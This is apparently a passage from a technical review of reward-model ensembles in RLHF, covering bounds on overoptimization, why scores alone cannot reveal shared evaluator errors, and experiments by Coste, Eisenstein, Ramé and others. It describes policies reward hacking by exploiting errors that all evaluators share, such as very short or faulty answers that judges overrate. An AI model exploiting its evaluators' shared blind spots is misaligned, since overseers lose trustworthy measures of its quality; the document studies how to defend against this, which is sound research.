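A developer may care more about regret, meaning how much worse the winner is than the best candidate in the sample. If a worse candidate wins, its error must exceed the best candidate's error by at least the difference in quality. Regret therefore can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest errors, and its expected value is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$. In the simulation, expected regret stayed below 12% of that limit. But the simulation drew errors independently of quality, and regret could be much higher with an evaluator that systematically overrates bad replies.

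A similar bound covers training. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if a reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma^2$ under the starting policy, a policy at a KL divergence of $D$ nats from it can change the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$. The same inequality holds for the ensemble's error, with $v$ in place of $\sigma^2$. Wahi's bound is the special case in which the error has a limited range. At 10 nats, the average error can rise by at most 4.47 for one evaluator with unit variance and by 3.46 for an ensemble of five such evaluators with correlation 0.5.

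### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

To use these formulas, a developer needs to know the variance of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the developer cannot determine it from the evaluators' scores, however much data there is, without further assumptions.

Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the true quality of each reply and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

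$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h.$$

The new errors still average zero. Each score is the sum of quality, offset and error, so $h$ cancels, and the scores and the disagreement stay the same. But the shared error has changed from $c$ to $c - h$, and $h$ could have been almost anything, so very different shared errors can produce identical scores.

Suppose all five evaluators give higher scores to longer replies. They may be right that longer replies are better, or length may add nothing and all five overrate it. In the proof, $h$ is the credit for length, which can count as either quality or error. Adding a sixth evaluator with the same preference would not help settle which it is.

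The same problem arises with a single judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that statistical corrections for a judge's preference for some feature of an answer can depend entirely on the analyst's prior assumptions. Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, is an exception. An experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing their quality, so any change in the verdict must come from the order. Length is harder to isolate because changing an answer's length usually changes what it says.

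Extra assumptions can overcome the limit. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining LLM judges, assumes that scores depend on both true quality and hidden features, such as verbosity or formality, that influence all the judges. If its assumptions about the structure of those influences hold, it can separate them from quality without access to correct answers, but nobody can verify those assumptions from the scores alone.

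### Outside checks have errors too

The alternative is to compare the scores with outside evidence, such as human ratings, known answers or a held-out evaluator. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could measure error correlations because they had reference labels. An imperfect check brings a problem of its own, however. Suppose it reports $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the check's own error. Subtracting its report from each evaluator's score, after removing the offset, gives

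$$r_j - b_j - (q + \eta) = e_j - \eta.$$

The check's error $\eta$ enters every evaluator's apparent error as $-\eta$. If it has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the evaluators' errors, it adds $\tau^2$ to each apparent variance and to the covariance between every pair, which makes it indistinguishable from an error that all the evaluators share. Five independent evaluators with unit variance, measured against an equally noisy check, would appear to have a correlation of 0.5 and to be equivalent to 1.67 independent ones.

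Wrong reference labels have the same effect on accept-or-reject verdicts. If 2% of the labels were wrong, three independent judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would show an error correlation of about 0.20. Wrong labels could therefore account for some of the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues found for frontier judges. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed, but they ran that test on the ten small judges. Those judges err on more than a third of all pairs, so a few wrong labels affect their measured correlation much less.

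Two independent checks can remove the false shared error. The developer measures one set of apparent errors against each check and then computes the covariance between the two sets, instead of the covariance within either:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(e_j, e_k).$$

Every term containing $\eta_1$ or $\eta_2$ vanishes if the checks' errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. Afrin and Shihab simulated four evaluators whose mean had a true error variance of 0.625. A single check with unit noise gave an estimate of 1.626, and two checks gave 0.623.

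Real checks may not be independent. If a check has exactly the evaluators' shared error, so that $\eta = c$, subtracting its report cancels that error and makes the panel look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing checks that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. They also compared two held-out reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

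### Changing the combination rule

Zhou proves a limit on how much a cleverer way of combining accept-or-reject verdicts can catch that averaging misses. Zhou assumes that a single signal $s$, the plausibility of a wrong answer, drives all the judges' verdicts. Judge $i$ accepts with a probability $p_i(s)$ that never falls as $s$ rises, and the judges decide independently given $s$.

A combination rule is monotone if changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept can never change the panel's verdict from accept to reject. Majority voting is monotone, and so is the minimum rule. Any monotone rule that accepts when all the judges accept must satisfy

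$$P(\text{panel accepts} \mid s) \ge \prod_i p_i(s).$$

If every $p_i(s)$ approaches 1, the product does too. Five judges that each accept an answer with probability 99% will all accept it at least 95% of the time, and when they do, even the minimum rule, the strictest of these, will accept it.

Much of this conclusion is already in the assumption. If there are wrong answers that every judge is almost certain to accept, a panel of those judges will accept them. The proof adds that voting thresholds and weights cannot help with such answers. It doesn't establish how many there are, and it wouldn't apply to a panel with a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program. It also doesn't cover a rule that rejects answers with suspiciously unanimous approval, because that rule isn't monotone, but such a rule would also reject correct answers that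 every judge accepts.

Zhou tested whether three judges from different families gave independent verdicts on wrong answers from a policy that had trained against one of them. All three judges accepted 581 of these answers, and about 497 would be expected if their verdicts were independent. This 17% excess is fairly small, but by then each judge was accepting between 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so unanimous approval would have been common anyway. In the model's terms, training had already moved the answers towards high $s$. Low correlation among verdicts on a trained policy's answers is therefore weak evidence that a panel has no shared blind spot.

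### A test on 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab tested the averaging argument on five reward models, three of them from the same family. They formed all 31 panels of one to five models. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and they marked each answer right or wrong by an exact check of its final result. They used 200 problems to fit the combination rules and estimate variances, and the other 120 for the test.

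With all 32 candidates, the full panel selected a correct answer more often than single models did, by 0.028 on average (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). Overstatement, with prompt offsets removed, fell by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The baseline was the average over all five single models, so the result didn't depend on the choice of one model. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect on overstatement is much clearer than the effect on quality.

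The next table compares the combination rules on the full panel. The counts follow from the reported proportions.

| Rule | Correct answers selected on 120 problems |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen beforehand | 9 |
| *CARE* | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights that minimize estimated error variance | 13 |

None of the rules differed reliably from the plain mean. The minimum and the two other leading rules were ahead by a single problem, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer on 44 of the 120 problems, so every rule missed most of the correct answers available. The generator was also very weak (about 3% of its answers were right), and the result may not carry over to stronger models or other tasks.

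In an earlier run, Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective size of a four-model panel at only about 1.5. They measured errors against a single held-out reward model, so noise in that model may have made the panel's errors look more correlated than they were.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their measurements into a guarantee. They replaced the sub-Gaussian assumption with known limits on the scores, estimated the error variance from pairs of answers to the same problem, and added a margin for sampling error. With 80 pairs, the margin was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates, the guarantee was no better than the limit set by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

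### Rare errors, heavy tails and changing policies

The search bound depends on $v$, which describes the tails of the error, and the measured variance can be a poor substitute for it. Suppose 1% of candidates have a feature that makes every evaluator overrate them by three points, and the evaluators make no other errors. The variance of the error is only 0.089, and using it as $v$ gives a bound of 0.86 for 64 candidates. But there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 64 has the feature, and if the candidates are otherwise equally good, a candidate with the feature wins. The expected overstatement is then 1.39, which exceeds the bound. The smallest $v$ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption is about 0.96, eleven times the variance, which gives a valid but loose bound of 2.83. A developer whose sample missed the feature, as can easily happen in the earlier example, would estimate the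 variance as zero.

Errors with heavier tails can make a KL limit useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. A policy can produce outputs with an error above some value $t$ with a probability proportional to $1/t$. The average score then rises by at least a fixed amount, however large $t$ is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the starting policy, with no gain in true quality. Averaging several evaluators wouldn't prevent this, since one evaluator's enormous overrating can raise the mean by itself. The minimum rule would prevent it, unless the evaluators made their extreme errors on the same outputs.

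Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average reply, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. The extreme case is therefore unlikely for those models, but their errors could still do harm. The theoretical result that quality can keep rising when errors are light-tailed also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to fail in practice.

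Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches in which each new candidate can depend on the scores of earlier ones, provided that the next candidate's error still averages zero and has tails within $v$, given everything that has happened so far. Training tends to break this condition, because each update makes overrated outputs more likely and so pushes the average error of the next batch above zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude unrestricted training from their guarantee. Mroueh's inequality does hold for a trained policy, because it makes an assumption about the error's tails only under the starting policy. However, its limit on the error grows with the KL divergence, and the relevant tails include outputs that the starting policy almost never produces.

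## Experiments with a simulated human

Measuring how well an ensemble works requires knowing the true quality of the outputs at every stage of optimization. Coste and colleagues therefore adopted the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human. Coste and colleagues' October 2023 study was the first systematic test of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Gleave and Irving had trained ensembles of language reward models in 2022, but they used disagreement among the members to choose which comparisons to label next. According to Afrin and Shihab, this worked no better than choosing at random.

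### Five reward models that differ only in seed

The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, came from AlpacaFarm, an open toolkit for RLHF research. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Before optimization, it generated pairs of replies to 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which reply in each pair was labeled as preferred. Coste and colleagues used these labels to train ensembles of five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in most tests. The five shared a base model, training data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

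Human annotators typically agree with one another on 60% to 75% of comparisons. To imitate this, the researchers also trained reward models on a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, the minimum rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. All three rules still reached higher final gold scores than single reward models did on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

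Those percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum rule and 58.2% under the variance penalty. So at 12,500 candidates, the mean was still about as good as the other two rules.

PPO was a harder test. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered its final gold score.

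Coste and colleagues also extended a run with noisy labels and the small penalty to 10,000 steps. The ensembles' gold scores held up, and the researchers concluded that ensembling removes the need to stop training early. The run is weaker evidence for this than its length suggests, because a fixed KL penalty gives the objective a fixed optimum, and further steps add little optimization pressure once the policy is close to it.

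### When the minimum rule is safe

The case for the minimum rule is easiest to see by writing each member's score as true quality plus an error, $r_i = q + e_i$, with all the scores on one scale. Then

$$\min_i r_i = q + \min_i e_i.$$

If at least one member does not overestimate the reply, the smallest error is zero or negative, so the combined score is at most $q$. A poor reply then cannot get a high combined score, however much the other four members overrate it.

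Two results suggest that this condition often held in the experiment. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each of the five reward models separately, some led to overoptimization and others, including the one with the worst validation loss, did not. When PPO optimized the mean under noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold, as one would expect if the policy produced replies that only some members overrated. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

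The condition fails on the part of the joint blind spot where every member's error $e_i$ is positive. The smallest error is then positive too, so the combined score overstates the reply's quality. The table shows how often this would happen on ordinary replies if each member's error were normally distributed and equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Members | All overestimate, independent errors | All overestimate, correlation 0.5 |
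|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The last column follows from a symmetry. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared part $c$ and each member's own part $u_i$ have the same variance. All $n$ errors are positive when $-c$ is smaller than every $u_i$. Each of these $n+1$ quantities is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all the errors are positive is $1/(n+1)$, which falls slowly as the ensemble grows.

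Even where the condition holds, the minimum rule can pick the worse reply. Suppose one reply is worth 2 and its lowest score is 0.5, while another is worth 1 and its lowest score is 0.9. The rule picks the second reply, although it overestimates neither. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that such conservative scoring can reduce performance.

The paper's sample answers to one question illustrate what five similar models might all miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum rule and the variance penalty repeated themselves much less, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is about 14 miles from downtown. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably can't check such a distance, so using five of them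 would not help.

### What a simulated human leaves out

In this design the gold model both supplies the labels and grades the result. Suppose human annotators tend to overrate long or confident replies, and let $b$ be that bias. Reward models trained on their preferences would learn scores of roughly

$$r_i = q + b + e_i.$$

Every member would inherit $b$, and averaging would not remove it because the error is shared. In the simulation, the members learn $g + e_i$, where $g$ is the gold score, and the experimenter also measures quality by $g$, so only the errors $e_i$ can show up. AlpacaFarm's gold model may have learned some of the annotators' bias, but a policy that exploited this bias would appear to be improving.

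Random label noise does not reproduce the errors that human annotators share. If a quarter of the labels were wrong because annotators favoured the longer reply, all five members could learn to favour length. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random makes the data less informative but doesn't teach the members any particular wrong preference. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a model's judgments are more consistent than people's.

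Experiments with this design can still reveal some shared errors. The five members have the same base model and training data, so they could all misjudge an unfamiliar reply that the gold model judges correctly. The best-of-n results are evidence that such errors did little damage within 12,500 samples. But because the design omits a major source of shared error, an ensemble that succeeds here may still fail with human labels. If overoptimization occurs even in this setting, unbiased labels alone would not prevent it.

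### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one. Several groups looked for versions that use less of both in 2024, and all of them varied only what happens after pretraining.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built an ensemble of five reward models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The five reward models shared one base model, and each had its own correction. This required training only 4.53% of the parameters for a model of 350 million parameters, and 1.25% for one of 7 billion. With the larger model, the ensemble's accuracy on held-out preferences was 71.0%, compared with 68.5% for a single fully trained reward model.

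The members were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training and then barely distinguished good replies from overoptimized ones. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the members' $A$ matrices in different directions, which raised accuracy to 72.0% and made disagreement grow more steadily with optimization. Members with different weights can still share errors, since two different corrections can produce the same preference for long replies.

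Even with this more varied ensemble, optimizing the mean score led to significant overoptimization on a summarization task. Penalizing the standard deviation of the members' scores eliminated it. The gold model for this task had 6 billion parameters and had relabelled the training data. For a second task, question answering, Zhai and colleagues kept the original human labels and used a separate 3-billion-parameter model as the grader. This setup relied less on a simulated human, but the grader had trained on preferences from the same collection, so it could have learned the same annotator biases.

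*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the reward models' weights instead of their scores, which leaves only one model to run. The reward models, up to ten of them, were fine-tuned with different learning rates, dropout rates, data orders and starting checkpoints. A policy trained against the average of six models beat one trained against the best individual reward model 79.4% of the time. PaLM-L, the Google model that had produced the training labels, also judged this comparison.

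Quality, as scored by a separate, larger reward model, still rose and then fell. Averaging six models instead of two raised the peak and delayed the fall, but averaging ten instead of six only delayed the fall. Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with score averaging only for ensembles of two and did not test the minimum rule.

Ramé and colleagues' theory may explain why weight averaging copes well with random label noise. In a simplified model, each run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Averaging the scores of very many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$, while averaging their weights gives $p_j^2$, because the averaging scales the feature down by $p_j$ in each of two layers. A quirk that one run in five learns drops from 0.2 to 0.04. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight of 1, whether or not it reflects quality, so a shared error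 gains influence relative to features that only some runs learn. Ramé and colleagues expect that if every reward model relied mainly on the length of a summary, the average would too. Separately pretrained models can't be used to add variety, because weight averaging works only when the models share their pretraining.

In the smallest ensemble design, described in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), the members share the whole network except for the final layer. If the shared part has $M$ parameters and each final layer has $L$, $k$ members need $M + kL$ parameters, compared with $k(M+L)$ for separate models.

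*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested three such final layers, or heads, under the minimum rule. The reward models and policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the heads reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models but needed one epoch of reward training instead of three.

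The heads all use the same internal representation of a reply. If that representation misses something, such as whether a cited source exists, no head can penalize the reply for it. The heads still did as well as three separate models, which may mean that models differing only in seed add little variety. The test may also have been too easy to show a difference between the two designs. *UMM-RM* (2025), in a review of earlier methods, reports that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads, so sharing less of the network seems to help in some settings. Ahmed and colleagues' gold model also belonged to the same family as their reward models, so weaknesses common to the family would not have lowered the measured score.

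### Later results with larger models

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B, a policy with 7 billion parameters and reward models with up to 2.7 billion. Their ensembles had four members that differed only in random seed. They report that policies trained with PPO still overoptimized against the ensembles, which they attribute to the members overestimating the same unfamiliar replies.

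The researchers tested how well a reward model judges unsupported replies, meaning those containing a word or word fragment that was extremely improbable given the reward model's training data. In three runs, a single reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs of supported replies, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs of unsupported ones. Unsupported replies also became more common as training went on. These figures do not show that four models err on the same replies, but the length of the replies suggests that they may. Under the variance penalty, replies grew almost to the maximum length, so the models probably did not disagree enough about long replies to discourage them. Replies stayed shorter under the minimum rule.

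This may not contradict the 2023 results, though it appears to. Dai and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a separate method, so they seem to have run their ensembles without it. Coste and colleagues had also seen some overoptimization under PPO without the penalty.

The minimum rule did better in a test without a gold model. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies with the starting policy. The table gives the win rates, including the rate for their own method, which penalizes unsupported words during training.

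| Training | Win rate after 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on a single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum rule | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Penalty on unsupported words | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The policy trained with the minimum rule stayed slightly better than at the start, while the policy trained on a single model became worse. Penalizing unsupported words helped much more than the minimum rule did.

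A single reward model can also provide much of the protection that a seed ensemble offers. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build on GRPO, which reinforces replies that score above their group's average. They calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to push a reply to the other side of that average. If $A_j$ is the difference between reply $j$'s score and the group average, and $h_j$ is the reply's internal representation, the smallest such change is

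$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. Training then gives less weight to replies with a small $\Delta_j$. In tests with gold models on summarization and instruction following, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, with an ensemble using the variance penalty among its competitors.

The calculation is similar to checking how easily a slightly different head would disagree, but without training one. It therefore has the same weakness as an ensemble of heads. If the reward model firmly overrates a reply, $\Delta_j$ is large, and training reinforces the reply at nearly full strength.

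In grade-school mathematics, where known answers can replace a gold model, a policy also exploited errors shared by the evaluators in an ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as the policy settled on faulty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators rewarded.

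## Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds on human preference data

Coste and colleagues trained all five members of an ensemble from the same base model, as did the researchers who later developed more efficient ensembles. Reward models trained this way start with the same representations of text, so they may make the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022) raised this possibility in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* after their own ensembles did poorly.

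In one experiment, researchers fully fine-tuned several copies of the same pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy started with a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons. With 4,096 labels, using the copies' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random.

To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset, which gave them the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, where disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that people preferred a summary about as often as the ensemble predicted, but disagreement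 among its members only weakly indicated which predictions had larger errors.

Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a pretrained model made the ensemble members similar. They argued that fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained one, which also keeps the members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of a single large one, but did not try it. They tested only summarization. The correlation was still rising as they added members, so they thought thousands of members might also be enough.

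### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the missing experiment by pretraining T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed. The seed set the starting weights and determined which part of the training text the model saw, since no run got through all of C4, a collection of web pages.

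They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble combines all five from a single pretraining run.

Two of the three tasks used human preferences. People had compared summaries of Reddit posts for the summarization task and replies from a helpful assistant for the dialogue task. The third task was writing news summaries that stick to the facts of the article, and its reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

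### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, so accuracy on that data gives a developer little reason to choose one over another. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summarization, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The models diverged on optimized outputs. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when a training procedure reliably produces models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. Many reward functions fit the preference data about equally well, and the random seed helps determine which one training finds.

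Eisenstein and colleagues measured the divergence by having one reward model, the ranker, pick the best of many outputs and having the other models score that output. The next table gives the average scores for the best of 64 summaries and the best of 32 dialogue replies. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the drop between the two "scored by another model" columns as a share of the whole drop from the ranker's own score.

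| Task and model size | Unselected output | Choice scored by the ranker | By another model, same pretraining | By another model, different pretraining | Share of the drop due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| Summarization, 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| Summarization, 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |
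| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 52% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 41% |

Models that shared the ranker's pretraining run scored its choices higher than models from other runs did. They had learned to overrate some of the same outputs that the ranker did, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. Models from other runs may also share errors with the ranker, so their scores are not ground truth.

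Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the gap between models with the same and different pretraining does not disappear as models get larger. They are right, but on dialogue the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.13, and on both tasks the fine-tuning seed accounts for a growing share of the drop. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest, at 3 billion parameters, is small by current standards. If the pattern held for larger models, finetune ensembles of large models would have less of a disadvantage than those of small models.

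Reward models from the same pretraining run also chose the same output more often. Two models from the same run picked the same output out of 16 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 39% to 45%, depending on the task and size, for two from different runs. Chance agreement would be about 6%. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries grew less correlated, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

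Shared pretraining also affects how developers look for reward hacking. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, optimized a policy against one, and graded it with the other. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models had the same pretraining data, so the grader may have overrated some of the same outputs and made the hacking look milder than it was.

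### Choosing among candidates

Reward models from different pretraining runs disagree more about optimized outputs than those that share one, so a pretrain ensemble should catch more errors than a finetune ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling. They used a larger T5 reward model, with about 11 billion parameters, to judge how often the chosen output beat one from the starting policy. The table shows the win rates when the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

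| Task and model size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summarization, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summarization, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

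The pretrain ensemble came first in every row, beating the finetune ensemble by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. This advantage is modest but comparable to what a developer could gain from a much larger reward model. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on summarization and slightly better on dialogue. Finetune ensembles of the same size did worse than the 3-billion-parameter model on both tasks.

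On dialogue at the largest size, an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed gained 2.6 points over a single model, while the pretrain ensemble gained 3.7. On summarization, the gains were 2.0 and 4.7 points. Separate pretraining therefore mattered more for summarization.

The choice of combination rule made less difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum rule, which Coste and colleagues recommend, was generally worse. With the largest pretrain ensemble on summarization, for example, the minimum rule won 88.3% of the time and the mean 90.0%. The minimum rule may have done worse here because it guards against rare overestimates, which helps less in a short search, and this search stopped at 64 candidates, whereas Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500.

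The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, another Google language model that had not been trained on this data, as a judge for the largest reward models. PaLM 2 compared each pair of outputs eight times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the winner.

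On summarization, the pretrain ensemble did significantly better than the fine-tune ensemble (p < 0.001). On dialogue, the two did not differ significantly. Single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks (p < 0.001). But every pretrain ensemble of a given size used the same five pretraining runs, so these tests don't measure how much the result would vary with five new runs.

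### Training against the ensembles

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and the pretraining seeds made a larger difference. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty weights, roughly until it stopped improving. The table gives the large T5 evaluator's scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, ordered from the weakest optimization pressure to the strongest. The ensembles again used the mean.

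| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At a weight of 0.1, the kind of ensemble made little difference. At 0.025, the policy trained against the finetune ensemble had lost nearly all its gains, while the policy trained against the pretrain ensemble had lost less than a third of its score. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds delayed overoptimization, and an ensemble of five pretraining seeds delayed it further, but neither prevented it.

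Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With pretrain ensembles, the evaluator's score fell under stronger optimization only when the members were the smallest models. On summarization with 770-million-parameter members, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 raised the score from 1.85 to 2.04 for the pretrain ensemble but lowered it from 1.66 to 1.56 for the finetune ensemble.

At 3 billion parameters, the comparison between pretrain and finetune ensembles depended more on the rule for combining scores. With the weakest penalty on summarization, the mean gave almost equal scores, 2.37 for the pretrain ensemble and 2.36 for the finetune ensemble. The median gave 2.43 for the pretrain ensemble and 2.21 for the finetune ensemble. Policies trained with the same penalty weight can also reach different KL divergences, so Eisenstein and colleagues compared the whole trade-off between score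 and divergence. The pretrain ensembles did better on that comparison.

Evaluation with PaLM 2 mostly agreed with the T5 results. Policies trained against pretrain ensembles had equal or higher win rates at lower KL divergence, most clearly on dialogue, where the best-of-n test had shown no significant difference. However, the PaLM 2 evaluation also showed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluation, with win rates that fell as KL divergence grew. The scores in the table above may therefore be too high.

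Ensembles hardly helped with factual summaries, and those with different pretraining seeds performed about as well as those with different fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that because factuality is a narrow goal, every reward model favoured the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries. This was one of several hacks that no ensemble stopped.

### Why the pretraining run matters

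Pretraining determines the features that a reward model has to work with when fine-tuning begins. A simplified model shows how this can lead to shared errors. Suppose a base model represents a reply by two numbers, $a f_1$ and $b f_2$. Here $f_1$ is how confident the reply sounds, $f_2$ is how accurate it is, and $a$ and $b$ are how strongly pretraining has led the model to represent each feature. The reward model learns weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and gives the score

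$$r = w_1 a f_1 + w_2 b f_2.$$

Now suppose that in the preference data, confidence and accuracy always rise together by the same amount. The data then can't show which of the two people care about. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to $a$ and $b$, so if they start at random values $u_1$ and $u_2$, the trained score is

$$r = (u_1 a + c a^2) f_1 + (u_2 b + c b^2) f_2,$$

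where $c$ grows with training. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, confidence ends up counting about four times as much as accuracy once $c$ is large. A confident but inaccurate reply, with $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = -1$, scores about $+3c$.

A new fine-tuning seed changes only $u_1$ and $u_2$, so five reward models that differ only in that seed would all overrate the reply. A new pretraining seed could give $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the same reply would then score about $-3c$. The reward models from the two pretraining seeds would still rank every pair in the preference data correctly, with almost identical margins. In a real model, fine-tuning also changes the features, but it starts from the ones that pretraining produced.

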